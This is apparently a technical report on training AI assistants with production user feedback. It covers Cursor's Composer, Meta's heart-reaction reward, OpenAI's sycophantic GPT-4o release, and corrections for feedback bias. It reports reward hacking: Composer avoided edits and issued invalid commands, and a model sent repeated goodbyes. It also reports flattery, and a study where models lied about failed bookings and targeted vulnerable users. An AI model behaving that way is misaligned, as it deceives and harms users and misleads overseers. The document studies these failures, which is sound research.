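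Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on whether edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues collect these reactions, update the model, check it for regressions and release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, this training increased edit persistence by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut latency by 10.3%.

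These gains are in the behaviour that the training rewards, so they don't establish that the code was more correct. The shorter delay may also have made users less likely to complain. A higher persistence rate is ambiguous too, because an agent can raise it by avoiding difficult edits. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

### How the agent escaped bad rewards

Composer started to avoid difficult edits because part of its reward counted only the edits it made. If it asked a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, there was no code to penalise.

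An agent should ask what an ambiguous request means rather than guess, so a good reward would favour questions up to a point and then favour getting on with the work. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their reward function, which they don't describe, kept it favouring questions past that point. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply, but they noticed the trend and changed the reward.

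Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions. Neither system gave questions credit according to whether they improved the final result.

With the invalid commands mentioned earlier, Composer exploited a different rule, which left such attempts out of the training data. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid command scores 0. Training therefore favoured invalid commands whenever the chance of success was below half. Counting them as failures removed this advantage.

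An option with zero reward is sometimes appropriate. Tab also gets zero for showing nothing, which is intentional because a programmer can keep typing. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs the work done, so the reward must penalize avoiding it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people trying to finish their work notice when a model cheats. This is true only if the reward reflects their displeasure. In both cases users were presumably getting less done, but training kept favouring the behaviour until the developers changed what they counted.

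### How long to wait for the verdict

Messages and actions supply far more data than ratings. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, whereas 18% of WildChat follow-ups contained clear criticism or approval, even by the strictest definition above. Messages and actions are also more closely tied to the task, since a complaint can identify the faulty step and deleting an edit is direct evidence that the user didn't want it.

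Later messages and actions don't remove selection bias. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in one curated part of WildChat had no follow-up, which is as ambiguous as a missing rating. Writing a correction also takes effort, so people will write one more often when the task matters to them or they know enough to explain the mistake. Because of this, two reward models trained on equal amounts of data can differ. Peng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both found that data from many users worked better than the same amount from fewer.

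*Learning through Discernment* (2026) argues that actions have an advantage over words because they "carry no courtesy". A shopper may thank an assistant politely and then buy nothing. Later actions, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, can also reveal mistakes the user couldn't see at first.

Waiting longer to see whether programmers keep an agent's edits delays the use of this evidence in training, but can make it more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that within an hour programmers remove 10% of sound edits, because they change their minds, and 20% of edits with a hidden bug. Persistence then barely distinguishes good code from bad, since 90% of the sound edits and 80% of the buggy ones remain. After a month, programmers might have replaced 20% of the sound edits and 70% of the buggy ones, which would widen the difference in persistence from 10 percentage points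 to 50.

But Cursor could release more than 140 versions of Composer in that month. Jackson and colleagues prefer feedback on the current version because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Most Composer users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the data is recent but misses many of the bugs that appear only when the code is in use.

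## What happens when a model is trained on production ratings?

Meta and OpenAI have both described adding users' ratings to the rewards used to train an assistant. Meta compared three versions of its model on live users and published the results. OpenAI released its model to everyone in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI explained what it thought had gone wrong but gave no figures.

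### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last of these, they recorded whether new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They then tested whether this was associated with the share of Meta AI's first-day replies that drew each reaction, controlling for factors such as how many prompts the person had sent.

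| First-day reaction | Odds of staying, for each extra 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | × 0.93 |

If 30% of new users normally stay, someone who gives hearts to an extra tenth of the replies they receive has a 31.6% chance of staying. That is a small increase for a very large change in behaviour, since only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. It is also only a correlation. People who enjoy chatbots probably give more hearts and come back more often, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

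### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, based on the reply, the user's message and up to ten earlier turns. A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they upsampled replies with hearts to make up 100,000 of their million training examples. For an ideal classifier, this multiplies every reply's predicted odds of a heart by about 111 without changing how the replies rank.

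On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored replies with a heart higher than replies without one in 85% of random pairs. Some of this accuracy may come from detecting the type of conversation, because hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

A second test avoids that problem. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained to attract hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in how often it received hearts in a live A/B test, and found a correlation of 0.95. With only ten versions, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Several other signals worked about as well. Retention was much harder to predict, since it depends little on any single reply.

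### Three weights on live users

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The researchers repeatedly sampled four replies to a prompt, kept the best and updated the model towards it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

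| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well beyond chance, with a confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with an interval of 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and some people give hearts freely. If this clustering raised the variance by as little as 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant.

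Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The score differences are easier to interpret because the helpfulness model was a Bradley-Terry model, which relates them to preference probabilities. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means they would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

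The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get noticeably longer. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were also the main sources of hearts in the training data. A single average therefore doesn't show how much the benefit varied across types of conversation.

### Why the model started saying goodbye

Users often gave a heart when leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. As with the thumbs-up that users gave Meta's AI characters, these hearts probably had little to do with the farewell itself.

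The reward model could not detect this, so it gave farewells high scores. The assistant could write a farewell at any time, including when the user was not leaving. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye after every message.

Shapira and colleagues derive how much best-of-*N* selection favours such replies. Let *U* be a reply's reward rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One round of selection multiplies the reply's probability by

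*N* × *U*^(*N*−1).

With *N* = 4, a reply at the top of the ranking becomes four times as common, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as common, and one in the middle half as common. If farewells always ranked highest, one round would raise their share from 0.72% to just under 2.9%. Further rounds could raise it more, although the penalty for drifting works against this.

The training setup probably made farewells easier to exploit. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that the heart model scored. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

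They report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But the moderate version also used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as the baseline did. The moderate version therefore seems to have changed in the same direction as the aggressive one, but not far enough for anyone to notice by reading its replies.

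Asking fewer follow-up questions like "How can I help you further?" may do little harm, but the same training pressure could remove useful questions, which Meta's thumbs-up model for AI characters also undervalued.

### Refusals and facts

The heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried filtering these cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference. They relied instead on the separate safety reward, which limited the problem. Safety violations still rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. Wrongful refusals barely changed in the aggressive version (14.6%, against 14.9% for the baseline), so the extra violations did not simply come from the model refusing less often in general.

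The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. When the researchers read replies with hearts, they found many factual answers that users seemed to think were correct, so users were not ignoring facts. But a user who can't check an answer will give a heart to a convincing mistake too, which means the hearts contain little information about which answers are true. Tone is much easier to learn from them, and Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably only useful for improving tone and style.

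### The case for using hearts

Despite these faults, the heart model predicted how live users would react to a new version, as its developers intended. It ranked the three trained versions correctly, even though two of them had been optimised against it. Live hearts rose along with the model's score, whereas in many cases of reward hacking the real reward falls as the predicted one rises. The weakness was therefore more in what a heart measures than in the model's predictions.

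A company could use such a model to score new versions of its assistant before release, without training on the scores. If the score fell sharply, developers would know that users would probably be less pleased. Han and colleagues recommend this use, combined with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They say the score alone mostly captures a positive tone.

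One can also reasonably argue for training with a small weight. The moderate version probably attracted more hearts, and although it was less helpful, its win rate in head-to-head comparisons was close to 50%. The helpfulness score reflects annotators' guidelines, so users may not mind part of that loss. For example, someone who wants company may prefer a warm reply to a thorough one. This argument doesn't justify the rise in safety violations, which was as large at the moderate weight as at the aggressive one.

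Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but they report no retention figures for the live test. They suggest that a model that keeps saying goodbye may please people briefly but reduce long-term use. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious and used their models of user reactions only to help rank candidate replies.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

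In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered users, and OpenAI also found that it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

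OpenAI had several chances to stop the release. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language.

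The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

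The A/B test could not have been an independent check. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs ratings were also part of the reward. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. Releasing the most popular of several candidates is also best-of-*N* selection, applied to whole models instead of single replies. A company that never trained on ratings could still select a flattering model this way.

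It is less obvious why the model did well in the test and badly in public. Users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies. The people who complained may also have been a minority, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. OpenAI has not published the ratings from when everyone had the new model, so outsiders can't tell whether most users disliked it.

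### What OpenAI did and did not blame on the ratings

OpenAI's explanation is that the changes together diluted its primary reward, which until then had kept the model from flattering people too much. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering reply 0.4 points less than a plain one, while the thumbs reward gives it 0.6 points more. If the thumbs reward has weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the overall advantage of flattery is

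−0.4 × (1 − *w*) + 0.6 × *w* = *w* − 0.4.

Training reduces flattery at any weight below 0.4 and increases it at any weight above. The earlier model flattered users in 20% of its replies. After training at an optimisation pressure of 10, that share falls to 3% with *w* = 0.2 but rises to 40% with *w* = 0.5. How each reward scores flattery is the same in both cases, and only the balance between the rewards differs. A company can therefore add a signal that seems harmless at a low weight and see a sudden change in behaviour when it raises the weight.

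OpenAI said that each of the changes, including the thumbs reward, "may have played a part", and that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It considered the thumbs signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It did not report how heavily the thumbs reward was weighted or give results for a model trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

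Other statements put more of the blame on feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

However, the new thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI introduced it in April and the model was already flattering users in March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, among those updates. Earlier uses of thumbs data might have contributed, since OpenAI described such data as a regular part of shaping its models, but so might the other stages of training that produce sycophancy.

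### What OpenAI has said since

Immediately after the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also made sycophancy tests part of its release process and said it would block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain how. The company was also working on ways to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, in addition to whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. This measure would not have caught the April problem, because users returned to HH more often.

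OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, which validated users less. Some users found it colder, and by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean relying more on user feedback to increase engagement, even at the risk of more sycophancy. It could also mean correcting the signals for their biases. The report doesn't specify which signals Altman meant, but it does show that OpenAI had not given up on such data after the April episode.

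### Targeting the users who reward it

The change in tone was broad enough in both companies' models for people to notice. A model could also learn to behave badly only with the few users who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using KTO, which makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. They repeated the process with the new model.

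They built four settings in which pleasing the user conflicted with helping them.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
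| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme during training. At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of therapy users who did so. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

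The arithmetic explains why targeting pays. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement.

| Policy | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 98% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2% |
| Encouragement only for those who reward it | 100% |

The targeted policy gets the best ratings of the three but raises average approval by only two percentage points, which a company watching the average would see as a slight improvement. A model has less opportunity to target annotators, because it usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, whereas a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user.

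Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the problem. They don't include the cues that set off the behaviour, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harm, the scores did not differ at all.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only in part. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. The filter missed this because each such reply looked harmless.

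The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the results can't show how often real users reward harmful replies. They argue, plausibly, that it is enough for a small minority to do so, but the model also needs enough data about that minority to learn to target it. In the simulation, users could rate every conversation. If 2% of Meta's 100,000 hearts came from such users, that would be 2,000 hearts, only some of them on conversations where encouragement did harm.

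The cues were also unusually clear. The vulnerable users' backgrounds typically implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers found that the result did not depend on this wording. In a real product, a model would have to infer these traits from the conversation or stored memories.

### When each version shapes the next round of data

Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every update, as a company with a live product does. Users can rate only what the current version writes. Their ratings train the next version, which writes more of what they rated highly, so the next round of data contains more of it too.

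If every round starts from the previous model and the reward stays the same, the formula for training from the first section applies again each time. After *k* rounds,

π_*k*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(*k*β*r*(*x*, *y*)).

Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round at ten times the pressure. In the earlier flattery example, ten rounds at β = 1 raise flattery from 20% of replies to 97%, even though each round looks cautious by itself. If every round started from the original model and used the same reward, flattery would stay at 29%, its level after one round.

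*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in experiments. The researchers gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained successive versions on the output of the one before. When the models only imitated earlier output, the trait usually persisted or faded. The researchers then used DPO, treating the latest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected. This stands in for users who always prefer the newer version. The trait reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the last model, but mostly didn't when each round started again from the original.

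This suggests that companies could limit the loop by restarting from an earlier model instead of updating the current one indefinitely. But the DPO experiments did not include sycophancy, and the simulated preference never changed. Roe and colleagues point out that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, which would stop the loop, though perhaps only after the trait had become annoying.

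Restarting also fails if the old model's habits remain in the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The Nerdy personality later produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per reply as ChatGPT did otherwise.

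The habit spread beyond that personality during training. OpenAI used text written by its models as examples for later models to imitate, and found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already removed the reward and retired the personality, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the new model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. A habit that users rewarded could spread in the same way, although this reward did not come from user ratings. If that habit were flattery, it would be much harder to find in the data than the word "goblin".

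Training on production ratings also reduces the evidence about behaviors it makes rarer. Suppose an assistant ends 100,000 of every million replies with a question, and 0.1% of these replies get a heart. That gives 100 hearts, enough to estimate the heart rate to within about 20%. If two rounds of training each halve the number of questions, only 25 hearts remain and the margin of error grows to about 40%. The company would then find it harder to correct an early mistake about whether users welcome questions.

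Users change as well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which a better model gets worse feedback because people trust it with harder work. A hundred people ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models write something usable 90% of the time, but the first model's emails are usually generic and the second's are usually excellent. People who get an excellent email then ask for help with a sensitive message, while those who get a generic one ask for another routine email.

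| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Usable replies to second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The second model is at least as good as the first at both tasks, yet users would copy fewer of its replies. An A/B test based on copying would favour the first model by 11.1 percentage points in the second round. If both models had received the first model's mix of second requests, the second model would have led by 4.4 points. The change in what people ask accounts for the 15.6-point difference between these two results.

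A model trained on production ratings could raise its score by steering people towards easy requests, without getting better at anything. Conversely, if users have learned not to bring difficult work to an assistant, a new version that can do it may score no higher at first because nobody asks it to. Li therefore recommends reporting which tasks people brought to each model and how well it did on each, alongside the overall score.

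## Which search corrections carry over to AI assistants?

A company that trains on production feedback could first correct it for bias, as search engines do with clicks. Each search correction works only under certain conditions, most of which concern ranked lists. Assistant logs meet some of these conditions but not others, and in one respect they are better than search logs.

### Random order for side-by-side choices

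The swap experiments from search transfer directly to products that show two replies and ask the user to pick one, because the company controls where each reply appears. Randomising the positions also harms users less than it does in search. Swapping search results moves a worse result to the top for some people, while two new replies have no existing ranking to disrupt.

Suppose users choose completion A 93% of the time when it is on top and 28% of the time when it is at the bottom, as in the earlier example. If the top position adds a constant *b* to a completion's score, the log-odds of choosing A are *r* + *b* in the first arrangement and *r* − *b* in the second, where *r* is A's true lead. Therefore

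*r* = ½ × [logit(0.93) + logit(0.28)] ≈ 0.8

*b* = ½ × [logit(0.93) − logit(0.28)] ≈ 1.8,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This removes the effect of position from the choices people made, but someone who ignores both replies leaves no choice to correct.

Swapping positions can't help correct bias in users' reactions to a single reply. A search engine can move a page from rank 1 to rank 3 without changing its text. An assistant writes a new reply each time and shows it in one place, so the company almost never sees how users react to the same text under different conditions.

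### Why position weights don't fit a single reply

In search, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides by the rate at which users examine a result, which depends on the result's rank, and rank is separate from relevance. In chat, the chance that a satisfied user reacts depends on the reply's task, tone and place in the conversation. For example, a satisfied user is more likely to copy a finished letter than a clarifying question. Engineers can't change that chance without rewriting the reply, which may also change how much people like it.

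The log records only how often users both approve and react. Both rows below produce the same record.

| Users who approve | Approving users who react | Recorded reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 8% | 10% | 0.8% |

Because 0.8 × 0.01 and 0.08 × 0.1 both equal 0.008, a billion more replies of the same kind would only confirm the 0.8%. Without further assumptions, we can conclude from the log only that at least 0.8% of users approve.

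Statisticians call this a positive-unlabelled data problem, because the data has some certain positives and no certain negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call it "ill-defined" when the propensity (the probability that a positive is labelled) is unknown. They point out that a propensity of 1 everywhere and a classifier that predicts the recorded labels explain the data perfectly. For an assistant, this would mean that everyone who likes a reply copies it and every silent user is dissatisfied. A model can therefore predict future reactions very well and still misclassify silent users.

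The simplest way out is to assume that every liked reply has the same chance *c* of drawing a reaction. Then

P(user approves) = P(recorded reaction) ÷ *c*,

and ranking replies by their raw reaction rates already puts them in the right order. This assumption is often false, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes. Its alternative lets the propensity vary with an example's features, and this improved results in its experiments.

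Bekker and Davis need two further assumptions to estimate a varying propensity. Engineers must know the few features that the propensity depends on, and every group defined by those features must contain some examples that are certainly positive. For instance, any web page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial, whatever other features influenced the person who labelled it.

In the earlier example, 0.8% of coding replies and 6% of companionship replies drew a thumbs-up. Suppose that propensity depends only on the task, and that the best replies in each task satisfy everyone. The propensity for each task is then the thumbs-up rate of its best replies. If those rates are 1% in coding and 10% in companionship, dividing the overall rates by them gives the true satisfaction rates of 80% and 60%.

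Neither assumption is safe for an assistant. A reply's tone and form also affect who reacts, and it is hard to name a reply in a companionship chat that would certainly please everyone. Bekker and Davis mention that labelling a small random sample can give the overall share of positives, but those labels must come from outside the log.

Schnabel and colleagues show that inexact propensities can still reduce bias, as long as they are better than assuming that every item has the same chance of a rating. However, the remaining bias can leave two tasks in the wrong order. If satisfied companionship users are ten times as likely to react as satisfied coding users, but the company guesses five times, its correction shrinks companionship's apparent lead from 7.5-fold to 1.5-fold. The true figure would put companionship behind coding.

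For training, differences between tasks may not matter much. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, describe a common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several replies to the same prompt and gives each one the score

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Multiplying every reward in the group by the same number leaves these scores unchanged, so if coding users react a tenth as often as other users, the factor of a tenth cancels. A difference in propensity between two replies to the same prompt, such as a draft and a clarifying question, doesn't cancel. These differences most need correction, and they are also the hardest to separate from preference.

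### How ImplicitRM interprets silence

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to learn approval and propensity together from reactions such as copying a reply. A frozen language model turns each conversation and reply into a list of numbers. One small network uses this list to estimate *ŷ*, the probability that the user approves, and another uses it to estimate *t̂*, the probability that the user is inclined to act on approval.

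The method first sorts replies into the four situations described at the start of the report. Wang and colleagues call them positive-active, negative-active, positive-passive and negative-passive. A copied reply is certainly positive-active. A reply that nobody copied belongs to one of the other three groups, with these probabilities:

positive-passive: *ŷ*(1 − *t̂*)/(1 − *ŷt̂*)

negative-active: (1 − *ŷ*)*t̂*/(1 − *ŷt̂*)

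negative-passive: (1 − *ŷ*)(1 − *t̂*)/(1 − *ŷt̂*).

The denominator is the probability of silence. (The full formulas add a tiny constant for numerical stability.) The expectation step of EM in search works the same way.

The earlier letter to a landlord shows what the formulas do when both estimates are correct.

| | Finished draft | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve (*ŷ*) | 60% | 80% |
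| Approving users who copy (*t̂*) | 50% | 2% |
| Silent reply is positive-passive | 42.9% | 79.7% |
| Silent reply is negative-active | 28.6% | 0.4% |
| Silent reply is negative-passive | 28.6% | 19.9% |

Silence after the draft is moderate evidence against it, while silence after the questions means almost nothing.

The next step turns these probabilities into training labels. Let *w* be the probability that a reply is in either of the positive groups, and *v* the probability that it is in either of the active groups. The two networks minimise the averages of

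approval loss = −[*w* log *ŷ* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

action loss = −[*v* log *t̂* + (1 − *v*) log(1 − *t̂*)].

A copied draft has *w* = 1, and an uncopied one has *w* = 0.429, where a naive classifier would use 0. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current estimates and updating both networks with those probabilities held fixed.

Wang and colleagues prove that the approval loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss the company would calculate if it knew every user's true preference. For the draft, each of the 30% of users who copy it counts as 1 and each of the other 70% counts as 0.429, so the average label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.429 = 0.6, which is the true approval rate.

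### Results with simulated silence

To test the method, Wang and colleagues split the explicit ratings in three public datasets into good and bad, then hid some of the good ones. They trained reward models on the remaining ratings and compared the models' predictions with the full ratings of held-out replies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that a model explains.

| Dataset | Naive | Plain IPS | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
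|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Plain inverse propensity scoring (IPS) did worse on HelpSteer than the naive method, which counts missing feedback as dislike, and barely better on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods were developed for explicit ratings, so their adapted versions still treat unlabelled replies as negative. The best rivals to ImplicitRM were methods for positive-unlabelled data or for mistaken labels. They achieved more than 80% of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method on every dataset, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from recognising that users may like a reply without giving feedback.

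The improvement carried over to a trained assistant. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for safety with each reward model and tested it on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. A language-model judge rated 83.8% of its responses safe after training with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best competing method and 92.6% with ImplicitRM.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter

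The theorem requires correct group probabilities, which can't be checked from the log. Suppose the networks swapped the two probabilities for clarifying questions, estimating that 2% of users approve and 80% are disposed to act. The predicted copy rate would still be 1.6%. A silent reply would have a 0.4% chance of being positive-passive, so the average training label would be 0.016 + 0.984 × 0.004 = 0.02. Training would therefore leave the wrong approval estimate of 2% in place, just as it would leave the correct estimate of 80%.

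The equations are also symmetric, so swapping *ŷ* and *t̂* throughout only swaps the two losses. The two networks have the same design and take the same features as input, so nothing in the objective determines which of them learns approval. Position-based models in search avoid this ambiguity because the part that estimates attention takes only the rank as input. An assistant's developers could similarly restrict the inputs, for example by letting *t̂* depend only on the task, but then *t̂* could not distinguish a draft from a question.

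The experiments didn't test these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues made the simulated chance of a reaction depend only on whether the rating was good, so every liked reply had the same chance of a recorded reaction, whatever its task or tone. In this easy case, raw reaction rates rank replies correctly if there is enough data. The naive method may have had a poor R² partly because its scores were all too low, which wouldn't affect the choice between two replies. The safety results suggest that scale isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers trained with GRPO, which isn't affected by the scale of the scores.

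When the researchers froze the network that estimates action, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. They take this as evidence that propensity varies between replies. But propensity didn't vary among liked replies in their simulation, so R² may have fallen because the network was frozen at unsuitable values.

Real feedback is also much sparser than the feedback in the tests. The researchers varied the share of liked replies that drew a reaction from 10% to 90%, and ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout. Meta AI's heart rate was 0.1%. If users liked half of its messages, only 0.2% of liked replies drew a heart, a fiftieth of the lowest rate tested. ImplicitRM is a sound way to use propensities when engineers have good reason to believe them, but there is no evidence yet that it can estimate them from a real assistant's log.

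### Correcting for what the old model wrote

Search engines also correct for which documents the old ranker chose to show. The equivalent for assistants is off-policy correction, which uses reactions to an old model's replies to estimate how a new model would do. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply inverse propensity scoring to whole outputs, including structured ones. With rewards *R*, the estimate from *n* logged replies is

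(1/*n*) × Σ *R*_*i* × π_new(*y*_*i* | *x*_*i*)/π_old(*y*_*i* | *x*_*i*).

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write a reply, the reaction to that reply counts twice. Assistants have an advantage over search because a language model calculates the probability of every token as it writes, so the company only has to save these probabilities. The saved probabilities may differ slightly from those the training software calculates, a mismatch that *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to correct.

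Saved probabilities don't help with replies that the old model almost never wrote. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the model had no chance of writing some replies, learning can stay suboptimal however large the log becomes.

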